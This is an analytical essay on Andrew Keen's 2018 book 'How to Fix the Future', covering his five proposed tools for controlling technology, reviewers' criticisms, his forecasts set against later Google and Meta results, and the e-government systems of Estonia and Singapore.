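# Andrew Keen's "How to Fix the Future" (2018) and its five tools for controlling technology

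## Keen's criticism of the internet and the problem the book sets out to solve

*How to Fix the Future* is a 2018 book by Andrew Keen, a British-American writer and former internet entrepreneur. Keen argues that computers and the internet have cost people much of their agency, his word for the power to shape their own lives and societies. He thinks societies can recover it much as they civilised industrial capitalism, with five tools: regulation, competitive innovation, social responsibility, worker and consumer choice, and education. Keen had made his name with his three earlier books, which attacked the internet.

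### Career and earlier books

Keen comes from north London. He studied history at the University of London and political science at Berkeley, then taught at universities in Massachusetts. In 1995 he founded Audiocafe.com, an online music company, in Silicon Valley. Intel and the German software firm SAP invested in it, but it folded in April 2000. *The Internet is Not the Answer*, Prospect's short review of Keen's third book, called the company a flop and found personal resentment in his attacks on the Silicon Valley rich. In a 2012 interview, IdeaMensch's *Andrew Keen*, he said he had failed in all his start-ups, but also that everything he says on the internet is a self-promotional lie.

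Keen's first book, *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), argues that free, unedited material from amateurs was ruining the professional newspapers, record companies and publishers on which culture depends. Its target is what was then called Web 2.0, sites such as YouTube, Wikipedia and MySpace whose users supply the content. Without the authority of the professionals, he told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2007), "all we have is opinion chaos". In *Digital Vertigo* (2012), he argued that social networks trap their users in a kind of panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate, and that people give up privacy and solitude to be there. Social media is "splintering our identities", according to a line quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Digital Vertigo*. *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015) makes a more economic argument,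 that the internet was supposed to bring opportunity and democracy but deepened inequality while a handful of companies took the money and the power.

### From polemic to remedies

Some of the best-known people in the business treated Keen as a provocateur. Tim O'Reilly is the technology publisher who led the 2004 brainstorming session that, according to Prospect, produced the phrase "Web 2.0". He said in a 2008 documentary that Keen was only looking for an angle to sell a book and that his rants had no substance. The media critic Jeff Jarvis summed up Keen's thinking as "Snobs.com" and asked his blog's readers whether to debate him or shun him, according to China Daily's *Is the Internet killing culture?* (2007). The two then agreed to debate online. Jarvis also called the book "the worst of link bait", as Slager quotes in *Introduction to Andrew Keen*, the text of a 2018 welcome to Keen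 at the John Adams Institute in Amsterdam.

Clay Shirky, an internet enthusiast who lectured on new media at New York University, went to a conference in 2007 eager to argue with Keen but ended up defending him. Shirky wrote afterwards that enthusiasts talked about the internet's obvious catastrophes among themselves but not in public.

The more damaging criticism came from reviewers who examined the books closely. Farrell (2012), reviewing *Digital Vertigo* for Times Higher Education, found the book lazy and incoherent. Farrell also noted that Keen contradicted himself by condemning a system in which a few "super-nodes" absorb public attention while repeatedly telling readers that he hoped to become one. In *Andrew Keen rages against the machine* (2015), the Los Angeles Times reviewer complained that Keen had relied almost entirely on secondary sources. The reviewer thought proper reporting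 would have forced Keen to ask why people give so much time and money to Facebook, Google and Apple, and to admit that the internet benefits its users as well as harming them.

Slager observed that by 2018 Keen's complaints had come to sound like mainstream analysis rather than trolling. This followed the rapid spread of fake news and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. John Naughton of the Guardian, in an extract collected in Literary Hub's *How to Fix the Future*, wrote that Keen's scepticism "now looks prescient". Even O'Reilly has since been a guest on Keen's interview show.

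By the time Keen's criticisms had been proved right, many other writers were publishing similar books, which made another one harder to sell. In an interview for Literary Hub, *How Do We Ever Escape Surveillance Capitalism?*, the journalist Noam Cohen teased Keen about his "pivot" to solutions, and Keen conceded the point. He said bookshops were full of critiques of Big Tech and suspected that the market for such polemics was "now close to saturation". He added that economics was only part of his motive. He thought it was obvious by then that the future was broken, and that the open question was how to fix it.

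Keen was interested in remedies before *How to Fix the Future*. In 2007 he told Michigan Public's listeners that he rejected technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. He said people had made the technology and needed to manage its consequences. Penguin Random House's description of his first book also promises "concrete solutions". For the 2018 book, Keen made solutions his main subject and went out to look for them.

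### The 2018 book

Atlantic Monthly Press published the hardcover of *How to Fix the Future* on 6 February 2018, and a paperback followed in January 2019 (Grove Atlantic, 2018). According to Kirkus Reviews (2017), the book draws on nearly 100 interviews. Keen told Cohen that he had flown more than 250,000 miles to countries including Estonia, India, Russia, Singapore and Germany. Given this research, the old charge that he cut and pasted from other people's articles no longer fits.

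Richland Library's catalogue entry for *How to Fix the Future* (2018) lists the chapters in order. The book opens with an introduction, "We've been here before", followed by "More's Law", "Five tools for fixing the future" and "What is broken". The next two chapters share the title "Utopia: a case study" and are labelled book one and book two, after the two books of Thomas More's *Utopia*. Each tool then has its own chapter (regulation, competitive innovation, civic responsibility, labor and consumer power, education) before the conclusion. Keen introduces his tools before the chapter on what is broken, which is unusual for a book of remedies, so he relies heavily on "More's Law" to establish the problem.

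### The diagnosis

The chapter *More's Law*, whose opening is available as an e-book sample on Perlego, begins in a run-down former carpet factory in Berlin. Investors, entrepreneurs and technologists at an event on encryption and decentralisation are watching Edward Snowden on a large screen. Snowden is the former CIA contractor who leaked classified documents about American government surveillance and fled to Russia. He tells them that "what we are losing is a sense of agency in our societies" and calls this an existential threat. Keen draws the central question of his book from this remark, asking how people can reassert their agency over technology.

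Snowden approaches agency through privacy. He calls privacy "the right to the self" and asks what it means when everyone is transparent and has no secrets. Keen notes that the idea is old, and points to "The Right to Privacy", the 1890 article in which the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded to the intrusions of photography by defending a right to be let alone. He contrasts Snowden's mood with the hopes of the pioneers. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, his science of communication and control, after the Greek word for a steersman, and at first believed that networked technology could guide humanity to a better world. Apple's 1984 commercial for the Macintosh showed a woman hurling a hammer at Big Brother's face. Keen writes that for Snowden, the steersman has turned into a jailor.

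Keen then argues more broadly that everything gets upgraded except people. He compares human progress with Moore's Law, which he describes as Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the processing power of chips would double about every eighteen months. Moore's article that year in fact projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and he lengthened the interval to two years in 1975. Keen's argument does not depend on the exact figure. Human beings, he writes, are no faster, smarter or more self-aware than they were in 1965. He cites the columnist Thomas Friedman, who attributes much of the world's political turmoil to a "mismatch" between technology and humanity, and Dov Seidman, who runs a firm that advises companies on ethics. Seidman describes the computer as a second brain that has outpaced our morality and beliefs, so that people now have to play "moral catch-up".

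Keen calls the outcome the Duality, a term he coins in opposition to the Singularity, the merging of humans and machines that Ray Kurzweil of Google predicts. Keen sees a widening chasm between people and smart machines, and another between technology companies and everybody else. He soon extends the term to the gap between rich and poor, and to the one between people with too much technology in their lives and people whom technology has put out of work.

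The last step in Keen's argument is that powerlessness leads to distrust. He cites the 2017 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey by a public relations firm, which recorded its largest-ever drop in trust in institutions and found trust in the media at a record low in seventeen countries. The survey is weaker support than it appears. Richard Edelman, the firm's head, blamed the fall on the recession that began in 2008 and on globalisation as well as on technological change, and a survey of trust cannot separate the effects of the three.

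The argument about speed also has a gap, because a machine can get faster without anyone losing control of it. Nobody feels powerless before a pocket calculator, for example. The claim becomes plausible if it is about institutions, since parliaments, courts and schools need years to respond to a product that has spread in months. Friedman's version is closer to this, because it treats the mismatch as a challenge of governance. In *Andrew Keen on How to Fix the Problems Technology has Created*, an interview for a consultancy's magazine (Mahajan, 2019), Keen said that societies always break the future and then fix it, but need "a generation or two". On his own figure of eighteen months, a thirty-year generation contains twenty doublings, a millionfold increase that no upgrade of human beings will match. His practical answer in the same interview was to slow the machines a little through regulation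 and to make people smarter about them.

### More's Law and *Utopia*

Keen answers Moore's Law, which describes what chips do, with "More's Law", named after Thomas More, the English lawyer and later Catholic saint who wrote *Utopia*. It holds that people have a responsibility to shape their society deliberately and make it better. Keen's main target is the idea that Moore's Law settles everything. He told Mahajan that the writer Kevin Kelly is a present-day "digital determinist", someone who regards the course of technology as inevitable. He compared the dispute to a sixteenth-century one between the civic humanism he finds in More and Martin Luther's doctrine of predestination, under which God has already decided each person's fate.

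More's *Utopia*, an account of an imaginary island commonwealth, was published in Louvain in December 1516. Keen describes the world of that time as being as unsettled as today's. The printing press was weakening the clergy's authority, Copernicus had moved the earth from the centre of the universe, and Luther's theology had denied people free will. Keen suggests that the book may have been partly meant to restore people's confidence. He is tentative about this in the chapter, but in conversation with Cohen he says outright that More's goal was to stress the importance of human agency.

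The contrast between More and Luther illustrates two attitudes to the future, but it does not explain why More wrote *Utopia*. Luther made his ninety-five theses public in October 1517, ten months after *Utopia* appeared, and published his main attack on free will in 1525. More did argue against Luther, but in the 1520s and in other books.

Keen takes an attitude from *Utopia* more than a blueprint. In *How to Fix the Future*, an interview with Matthews (2018) ahead of his Amsterdam talk, he described the book as half theory and half satire, half believing in the future and half sceptical of it, and thought the mixture healthy. Silicon Valley, by contrast, promises that the future will fix scarcity and inequality by itself, which he says history has repeatedly refuted. He calls himself one of "the maybes", realists and reformers who stand between the utopians and the dystopians and want to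 repair the damage without worshipping technology or demonising it. This position follows from More's Law. If the outcome depends on what people do, confident optimists and confident pessimists are both wrong to treat it as already settled.

### One problem or several?

An early reviewer of *The Cult of the Amateur* at HuffPost complained that Keen was so eager to condemn the internet that he "dredges up every Net problem he can". *How to Fix the Future* groups the problems under the word "agency", which may be one problem or a label for many. When Matthews asked Keen what he meant by it, he first gave a clear definition, which was controlling your own fate and shaping your world and society. He then listed companies that nobody understands or controls, technology that is sometimes addictive, and machines that people must master to keep their jobs even as the machines replace them.

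These problems have different causes, and solving one may not solve the others. Breaking up Facebook would reduce its market power, but ten smaller networks competing for the same users' attention could be just as habit-forming. Surveillance is at least two problems. Snowden's leaks concerned governments, while Keen's complaint about Google and Facebook concerns surveillance capitalism, in which companies give services away and earn money from the data they collect on their users. A privacy law that binds companies may not restrain an intelligence agency. The Los Angeles Times reviewer had already objected in 2015 that globalisation, deregulation and political dysfunction were more to blame for inequality than networks were, and that all three predated Mark Zuckerberg's arrival in Silicon Valley.

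Keen partly accepts this. He told Matthews that the big companies were "not the only problem", and he insists that no single tool will do, which suggests that he sees more than one fault. In each case, though, the result is that people live under arrangements they had little part in choosing and cannot easily change. This explains why he thinks the remedy has to be political as well as technical.

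A harder problem is that the definition combines a person's control over their own life with a society's control over its direction, and one can increase without the other or at its expense. Someone who deletes a Facebook account regains a little control over their own life but does almost nothing to increase society's control. A parliament that outlawed services offered free in exchange for personal data would be exercising society's control, but it would take away a bargain that many users might still accept, knowing the terms. Keen thinks consumers have been tricked into expecting things for free, so he would presumably side with the parliament.

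## The five tools, their historical precedents and the reviewers' objections

Keen assigns each of the five tools to a different group of people. In the chapter sampled on Perlego, he writes that legislators, innovators, citizens, consumers and educators have always repaired what people broke. He argues that the same five tools once brought factories, slaughterhouses and car makers under control, and that they will work on Google and Facebook if people use them together.

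### Regulation

Keen's model regulator is Margrethe Vestager, a former deputy prime minister of Denmark who was the EU's competition commissioner from 2014 to 2024. Antitrust law allows a company to dominate a market but not to use that dominance to shut rivals out of another market. In June 2017 Vestager fined Google €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping service above rival price-comparison sites in its search results. Her case against Apple relied instead on the EU's ban on subsidies that distort competition. In 2016 she ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion in unpaid tax from the company.

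Vestager told Keen that unregulated markets produce "winner-take-all" companies and leave start-ups without protection, according to DataEthics' *How To Fix The Future According to Andrew Keen*. Keen told Mahajan that Vestager did not idealise regulation and wanted only a level playing field.

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, three months after the book came out. It requires organisations to have a lawful ground, such as consent, for using personal data. It also lets people see, correct and sometimes erase what an organisation holds about them, and it allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Keen overstates its effect when he writes that under the GDPR our data is "ours. Ours alone". The regulation gives people rights over their data but not ownership, and companies may use it on several grounds other than consent.

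In a 2018 essay for The WorldPost, Keen also wrote that good regulation "always stimulates innovation" and that the GDPR was already producing a wave of privacy start-ups. Later evidence is against him. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated in 2022 that the GDPR caused about a third of them to be withdrawn. Losing some of those apps may have been justified, but the number of new apps also fell by half.

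### Competitive innovation

Entrepreneurs use this tool by building products that make money without exploiting their users. Some of the people Keen met want to rebuild the web so no company controls it. The excerpt on Grove Atlantic's page describes a 2016 summit in San Francisco where Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, spoke about digital monopolies and online surveillance. Its organiser, Brewster Kahle of the Internet Archive, told Keen that the pioneers had wanted reliability, privacy and fun from the internet but got only fun.

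John Borthwick, who founded the start-up incubator Betaworks, gave Keen a five-point plan. A reader on Goodreads lists the points as open technology platforms, antitrust regulation, human-centred design, the preservation of public space and a new social security system. Entrepreneurs can create the platforms and designs, but the other three points require government action.

Keen expects much from Germany, which he thinks is good at re-engineering other people's inventions. He interviewed the head of Cliqz, which made a browser that blocked tracking, and a co-founder of Eyeo, the company behind the ad blocker Adblock Plus. Eyeo had bought Flattr, a Swedish service that lets readers make small payments to the sites they use. Peter Sunde, a co-founder of Flattr, had earlier co-founded The Pirate Bay, a site notorious for pirated music and films. Keen told Cohen in the Literary Hub interview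 that he was encouraged that Sunde now wanted artists to earn money.

These companies have not threatened Google. Cliqz closed its browser and search engine in 2020. Eyeo described itself to Keen as a trustee of the consumer, but it charges large advertisers a fee to let approved advertisements through.

### Social responsibility

This chapter is about people who work in the technology industry or grew rich from it. According to Kirkus Reviews, Keen praises Mitch and Freada Kapor, who lead what he calls an ethical technology movement in Oakland, and a start-up that connects former prisoners with jobs. He scorns Mark Zuckerberg's promise to give away 99% of his fortune, because the money went into a company that may invest for profit.

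Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, wants software developers to sign a version of the Hippocratic oath promising to respect their users. Keen's WorldPost essay presents the proposal as good news, but he told Matthews that he was "not convinced that it's realistic or viable". His doubt is reasonable, because most programmers, unlike doctors, have no licence that they could lose for breaking their profession's rules.

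*Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore* (O'Shea, 2020) describes an existing but weaker version, the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, updated in 2018. One young programmer responded that he now knew what to tell his boss if asked to do something harmful again. However, the code cannot protect him if his boss insists.

### Worker and consumer choice

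Workers can organise, strike or sue, and consumers can pay for better products or stop using bad ones. *Is the internet good or bad?* (dalelately, 2018) reports that the film and music producer Jonathan Taplin suggested a "creative strike" by artists against the streaming sites. Keen also interviewed Shannon Liss-Riordan, a lawyer who sues companies such as Uber for treating their workers as independent contractors. The book credits her with an $84 million settlement for 385,000 Uber drivers, or about $218 each. But a judge rejected that deal as inadequate in August 2016, and Uber settled with a much smaller group for $20 million in 2019.

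Keen's main advice to consumers, which he gives in The WorldPost, is to pay cash for search and social networking as they do for food or rent. This would be harder for a poor household to afford than for a rich one. He also supports a guaranteed minimum income, mainly as a response to automation, but concedes that Swiss voters overwhelmingly rejected one.

Outside the book, Keen changed the names of these last two tools. He called them "consumer activism" and "citizen engagement" when he spoke to Mahajan, and "consumer articulation" and "citizen power" in a 2018 talk at the NEXT conference. He called them "consumer power" and "citizen engagement" in *Now Is the Time To Fix the Future* (Keen, 2019).

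The new names also change who is supposed to act. In the book, social responsibility falls largely on investors and executives, while "citizen power" in the talk means electing better politicians and standing up for musicians and cab drivers. The new labels no longer include workers. Electing better politicians is also how a democracy gets better regulation, so the five tools are not entirely separate.

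### Education

Keen thinks schools still train children for an industrial economy of orders and hierarchy. He wants them to teach creativity and empathy instead of relying on rote learning, because algorithms are taking over routine work. His examples are Montessori schools, where children choose much of their own work, and Waldorf schools, which emphasise art and craft. He told Cohen that education might have the greatest long-term effect of the five tools. It is also the slowest, since a child who starts school today will not vote or run a company for many years.

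### Why Keen combines them, and the case of car safety

Keen told Mahajan that regulation "on its own will fail". He reasons that each tool supplies something another lacks. A fine can weaken a monopoly, but consumers can switch only if somebody has built an alternative, and legislators rarely act until citizens press them.

His most developed precedent is American car safety. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that manufacturers were designing dangerous cars. According to O'Shea, Nader found that the industry spent 23 cents per car on safety research and about $700 per car on annual model changes, mostly for styling. In September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which imposed safety standards and created an agency to enforce them. Seat belts became compulsory equipment, and airbags and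 electronic stability control followed over the next decades.

O'Shea gives 47,700 road deaths in 1964, in a population of 190 million, and around 40,000 in 2018, in a population of 327 million. The death rate therefore fell from about 25 per 100,000 people to about 12. The improvement is greater per mile driven, because Americans now drive much more. According to federal statistics, deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2018, a drop of 80%.

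The law does not explain all of this decline. The rate had already dropped from about 24 in 1921 to just under 5 in 1961, which is nearly 4% a year, compared with about 3% a year after 1966. Roads, driving habits and emergency medicine also improved over the century. But the law may have helped more than this comparison suggests, because the rate had started to climb again in the early 1960s and the easiest gains may already have been made. A better method is to estimate the effect of each safety device separately. Charles Kahane did this for the federal road-safety agency in 2015 and estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts accounting for more than half.

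The seat belt partly supports Keen's idea of combining the tools. Innovation came first, as a Volvo engineer had developed the modern three-point belt by 1959. Nader's campaign then created public demand, and federal rules put belts in every new car. But only about 14% of Americans wore one in 1983, just before states began to require it, compared with about 90% by 2018. Regulation was therefore decisive both in getting belts installed and in getting people to wear them, while the other tools prepared for it or supported it.

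Education is a more awkward precedent, because General Motors' president argued in 1961 for teaching drivers to avoid accidents and dismissed safer design as "defeatism and wishful thinking". O'Shea concludes that an industry's talk of individual responsibility deserves suspicion. Keen also appeals to individual responsibility in his WorldPost essay, telling readers that each of them must confront the addictive "hooks" of the internet. But he then turns to design and writes that Silicon Valley will have to produce the digital equivalent of seat belts.

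One success cannot prove that all five tools are necessary, or show how much of each a society needs. Keen also chose a case that turned out well. He acknowledged to Cohen that industrialisation ended in totalitarianism in Germany and Russia, and to Mahajan that pollution and global warming remain unsolved. Cars also differ from social networks in a way that matters for his forecasts, because a manufacturer can add a seat belt and keep selling the same car, while Facebook cannot stop collecting data without changing how it earns its money.

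### What the reviewers thought

Most reviewers liked the book. Literary Hub classed one of the six reviews it collected as a rave, four as positive and one as mixed. Kirkus, which wrote the rave, found "valuable insights on preserving our humanity in a digital world". Nature called the book "an invigorating mix of principle and vision", although the publisher chose that extract.

John Naughton, whose blog post *Fixing the future?* introduces his Observer review, thought that none of Keen's ideas was new but that Keen at least had a programme. Naughton defended the ideas that sound unrealistic by pointing out that people once considered it unthinkable to stop sending small boys up chimneys. This example is a reason for patience more than evidence that Keen is right, because many other reforms are still considered unthinkable.

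Katie Hafner of the Washington Post called the book a "courageous attempt" at constructive solutions and was glad that Keen kept his indictments short. In the shortened version of her review in the Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2018), she also complained of inexcusable spelling mistakes and found him a little wide-eyed about Singapore. John Thornhill of the Financial Times gave the book a mixed review, finding "massive ladles of wishful thinking" in it.

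Larry Downes, in an analysis that the Daily Herald reprinted as *Can tech fix its own future?*, objected that Keen understates how hard it is to design and enforce rules for a fast-moving industry. Downes also suspected that European regulators pursued companies such as Google and Apple mainly because they were American. Vestager's record does not support this suspicion, since in 2016 she fined a cartel of mostly European truck makers €2.9 billion. The length of her Google and Apple cases does support his point about enforcement.

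Roberts (2018), in the Fortune review *How to Take the Internet Back From the Tech Companies*, gave the book some of its warmest praise, calling it "truly important". But he found few specific measures in it, and he criticized a "filler" chapter on education and a one-sided attack on YouTube and Spotify that he thought the entertainment industry could have written.

Keen's WorldPost essay partly answers the complaint about specific measures. He asks the Federal Trade Commission to examine Google's dominance of information and Amazon's of online shopping, and Congress to pass a data protection law modelled on the GDPR. He also wants the law to treat platforms as media companies, and he wants lawmakers to reconsider the "safe harbour" in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which he blames for letting platforms escape responsibility for illegal content. That is the wrong law for most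 of his purpose, because it covers copyright, while Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms most of their protection over other content. The essay lists targets for legislators but says little about how to draft the rules.

Keen partly agrees with Roberts about education. He told the NEXT audience that "it's all down to education" too often means that nobody has any idea how to fix the problem, but he still called education key and offered an argument about which human skills computers will not replace. That argument explains why the book has a chapter on education, but it does not show that Waldorf or Montessori pupils grow up with more control over technology than other children.

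Keen has no good answer to the charge of one-sidedness. In the talk he again accused platforms of profiting from other people's work but did not mention what musicians or listeners gain from them. The book also repeats the songwriter David Lowery's complaint that a million plays on the radio service Pandora earned him $16.89. That sum was only his share as a songwriter and left out the separate, larger royalty for the recording.

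### Two forecasts

In 2018 Keen told Cohen that regulation, particularly from Europe, was the tool people had used most effectively so far, and that he expected the others to matter more later. He was right that Europe would lead, but the legal cases took years. The EU's highest court upheld the Google shopping fine and the order against Apple on 10 September 2024, seven and eight years after Vestager's decisions. Eight days later, a lower court annulled another of her Google fines, worth €1.49 billion. The GDPR also led to large fines, including one in 2023 of €1.2 billion against Meta, Facebook's parent company, which was about 1% of Meta's revenue that year.

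Keen expected the Americans to catch up, and they have begun to. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, though a year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The settlement is larger than all of Vestager's fines against Google combined.

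Keen's other forecast was that the business model of Google and Facebook "isn't viable in the long run". He reasoned that people do not want companies to watch everything they do, just as they do not want to drive unsafe cars. The latest results give no sign of this:

| | Around the time of the book | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google / Alphabet | $79.4 billion from advertising in all of 2016 | $63.4 billion from search and related advertising, up 12% in a year |
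| Facebook / Meta | $40.7 billion in revenue in all of 2017 | $64.6 billion in revenue, up 26% in a year |

The Alphabet figure for 2026 comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's advertisements rose 8% and the price of each click rose 4%. Together those increases account for the 12% growth, so Google is not merely charging more to reach a shrinking audience. But Alphabet depends less on advertising than it did, because its cloud business now brings in almost a quarter of its revenue.

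Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users, 3% more than a year earlier. Keen told the NEXT audience that young people were fleeing Facebook, and American teenagers did leave it in large numbers. Many of them use Instagram, which Meta also owns.

Meta (2026) reports that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20% in a year. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the drop to legal settlements and spending on AI. Without the $9.9 billion charge for the states' settlement, the margin would have been about 35%.

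Keen was right about what people prefer. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, and its revenue fell slightly that year before growing again. People will turn down surveillance when refusing takes one tap and they lose nothing by it, but few have given up the services that track them.

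Keen's advice to pay has also been tried. In 2023 Meta asked Europeans to choose between paying a monthly fee and consenting to personalised advertising. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because it did not offer users who did not want to pay an equivalent service that used less of their data.

Keen set no date for the end of surveillance capitalism and thinks such repairs take a generation or two, so its growth over the past eight years doesn't prove him wrong. But he expected it to end because users would reject the model, and the growth counts against that reasoning. The pressure has come mostly from courts and regulators. Meta's settlement with the states requires it to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts, but still lets it sell advertising aimed at adults.

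## Estonia, Singapore and the other countries Keen reported from

In the two chapters he calls "Utopia: a case study", Keen looks for real counterparts to the imaginary island in Thomas More's *Utopia*. He looks mainly at Estonia and Singapore, two small states that had gone further than most in moving public services online.

### Estonia's bargain with its citizens

Estonia has about 1.3 million people and regained its independence from the Soviet Union in 1991. Keen (2018) reports in *Where in the world will you find the most advanced e-government?*, an extract from the book, that more than 95% of Estonians use a mandatory electronic identity card. The card gives them access to over 4,000 online services, including voting, taxes and health records.

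Andres Kütt, the chief architect at Estonia's Information System Authority, told Keen that agencies can look at a citizen's data, but the citizen has a right to know that they have looked. Kütt had checked his own records after driving to a lecture in Tallinn and found that a police officer had looked him up half an hour earlier. An unmarked police car had followed him because his number plate was dirty, and the officer had checked his licence and decided not to stop him.

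The theory behind the bargain comes from Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president from 2006 to 2016. He told Keen that the obsession with privacy is misguided and that the real issue is "data integrity", meaning that nobody has tampered with the records. Someone could kill Ilves by changing the blood type in his medical file, but could do him little harm just by knowing it. He thinks the state should therefore guarantee that data is genuine, much as it guarantees a currency. In return, people act online under their own names and answer for what they do. Ilves calls this a "Lockean contract", after the philosopher John Locke.

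Keen largely adopts this view in his 2018 Engelsberg Ideas essay *How to fix the future, Estonian style*. He suggests that trying to protect privacy may be misguided nostalgia, which is hard to reconcile with Snowden's defence of privacy at the start of Keen's book. He admits that people like Snowden would find the Estonian system chilling. The blood type is also a convenient example, because a leaked psychiatric record or HIV test can ruin someone's life even if it is accurate. In July 2021 a hacker copied about 286,000 identity photographs from an Estonian state database, and guaranteeing the integrity of the data did not protect the people pictured.

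The two parties to the contract are not equal either. Estonians can find out that an official has looked at their data, but they usually cannot refuse access, and they had little choice about the ID card. Taavi Kotka, a former government chief information officer, is quoted in Drechsler's *Pathfinder* (2018) as saying, "We didn't ask. We just forced it." Keen defines agency as control over your own fate, so he should have said more about a system that its engineers imposed.

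Estonia has also offered foreigners a digital identity since December 2014. E-residency lets them set up and run an Estonian company online, but it does not make them citizens or let them live in the country. The programme's director, Kaspar Korjus, told Keen he wanted 10 million e-residents by 2025. By early 2025 about 120,000 people had joined, a little over 1% of the target. They had founded more than 30,000 companies, which is a lot for a country of Estonia's size, but the scheme is more a useful business service than the new kind of citizenship that officials described to Keen.

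### How the card, X-Road and the access log work

The chip on the card holds two pairs of cryptographic keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents. Each pair has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key, which should never leave the chip. To log in, the holder puts the card in a reader and types a PIN. The website sends a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. A second PIN authorises a digital signature, which has the same legal force as a handwritten one.

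The card proves who someone is, but the data stays scattered, because every public authority runs its own systems. Since 2001 the authorities have exchanged data through a software layer called X-Road. Nortal, an Estonian software company, gives the example of an agency that needs a person's registered address:

1. The agency's system sends the request to the agency's own "security server".
2. That server signs and encrypts the request and sends it over the public internet to the security server of the population register.
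3. The register's server verifies who is asking, gets the address from the register and returns it by the same route.
4. Both sides log the exchange with a time stamp, and no copy stays at a central point.

This is why Estonians need to give the state each piece of information only once, a rule that e-Estonia's *X-road* calls the once-only principle. It also means a thief who breaks into one database does not automatically get into the others.

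The third part is the Data Tracker, which Estonia added to its state portal in 2017. People log in to see when officials or their systems have consulted their data. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each database owner is responsible for building its own connection, so the list is only as complete as the agencies make it. An early account by e-Estonia, the country's official promotional site, said that four major agencies were taking part and that people would be able to see the reason for each query. But *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a research topic set at the University of Tartu, lists the reasons among the things the tracker does not show, along with the exact data consulted and the employee who asked for it.

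Keen goes too far in writing that the government "must notify" citizens when it looks at their data and that nothing can happen secretly. Kütt learned about the police check because he looked for himself, and authorities can withhold entries that would endanger a criminal investigation. In 2025, the Tartu student Statsenko was still designing a phone app to send people such notifications, described in *State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders*.

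Notifications might not help much anyway. Nortal counted 1.3 million requests a day to the population register alone between December 2025 and May 2026, nearly one for every resident. Many of these are routine exchanges between computers, and a citizen would have to spot the improper one among them. The log probably deters nosy officials, but only if somebody checks it and the employer punishes misuse.

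### The 2017 card flaw

Three months before Keen's book came out, Estonia had to disable more than half of its identity cards. On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers had told the authorities about a flaw in the cards' chips, which were made by the German company Infineon. An attacker with enough computing power could work out a card's private key from its public key, then impersonate the holder or forge a signature.

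The government at first played down the danger. On 5 September it announced a "possible vulnerability" but said it did not justify cancelling the cards, according to the timeline in *Estonian eID article* (2017) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In October, Estonia held local elections with online voting on the vulnerable cards. Engineers released a software fix on 25 October, and the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

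The repair went well after a bad first few days. Cardholders could update their cards from a computer at home, and by the end of March 2018 they had renewed 494,000, or 95% of the cards in electronic use. The authority knew of no case where anyone had exploited the flaw, according to *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). Its later review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), estimated that the flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide, and concluded that the official warning channels had failed and that governments cannot fully solve problems in technology they only buy. This seriously limits Ilves's contract, in which the state promised to guarantee the integrity of its citizens' data. The guarantee depended on a foreign supplier's chip and on outside researchers who happened to find the fault.

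Estonians kept using the system. About 32% of voters voted online in October 2017, 44% in the 2019 parliamentary election and 51% in the 2023 parliamentary election. According to the e-Residency programme, 98% of people file their taxes entirely online.

### Singapore's Smart Nation

Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, launched Smart Nation in November 2014 to use data and networks across public services, business and daily life. It is built partly on Singpass, a single login for government services and many private ones. In his Engelsberg essay, Keen groups Singapore's system with Estonia's as an experiment that makes "both citizens and government fully accountable". According to Library Journal's review, he argues that Singapore uses technology to build trust in government, while China uses it to consolidate power.

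Singapore differs from Estonia on the point that matters most to Keen, which is whether citizens can see what the state does with their data. Its data protection act of 2012 does not apply to public agencies, and when Keen visited, the country offered citizens nothing like Estonia's access log, so the state could learn much more about them than they could about it. *Smart City, Small State* (Chong, 2021) describes Singapore's system as an "authoritarian-technocratic democracy" that pursued its digital ambitions from the top down. One party has governed since 1959, and since 2019 ministers have been able to order corrections to online statements they consider false.

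Katie Hafner's complaint that Keen was "wide-eyed" about Singapore is therefore fair, although she was criticizing more than his view of Singapore. In the fuller extract from her review on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, she says Keen's rosy tone "in parts" reminds her of Dorothy on her way to Oz.

The pandemic soon tested how far Singaporeans could trust their government's promises about data. In March 2020 the government released TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. Ministers promised that only contact tracers would use the data. On 4 January 2021 a junior minister, answering a question in parliament, said that the police could also obtain it under the Criminal Procedure Code. The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for Smart Nation, said that the police had done so in one murder investigation. He admitted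 that he had not thought of the code when he gave his earlier assurance.

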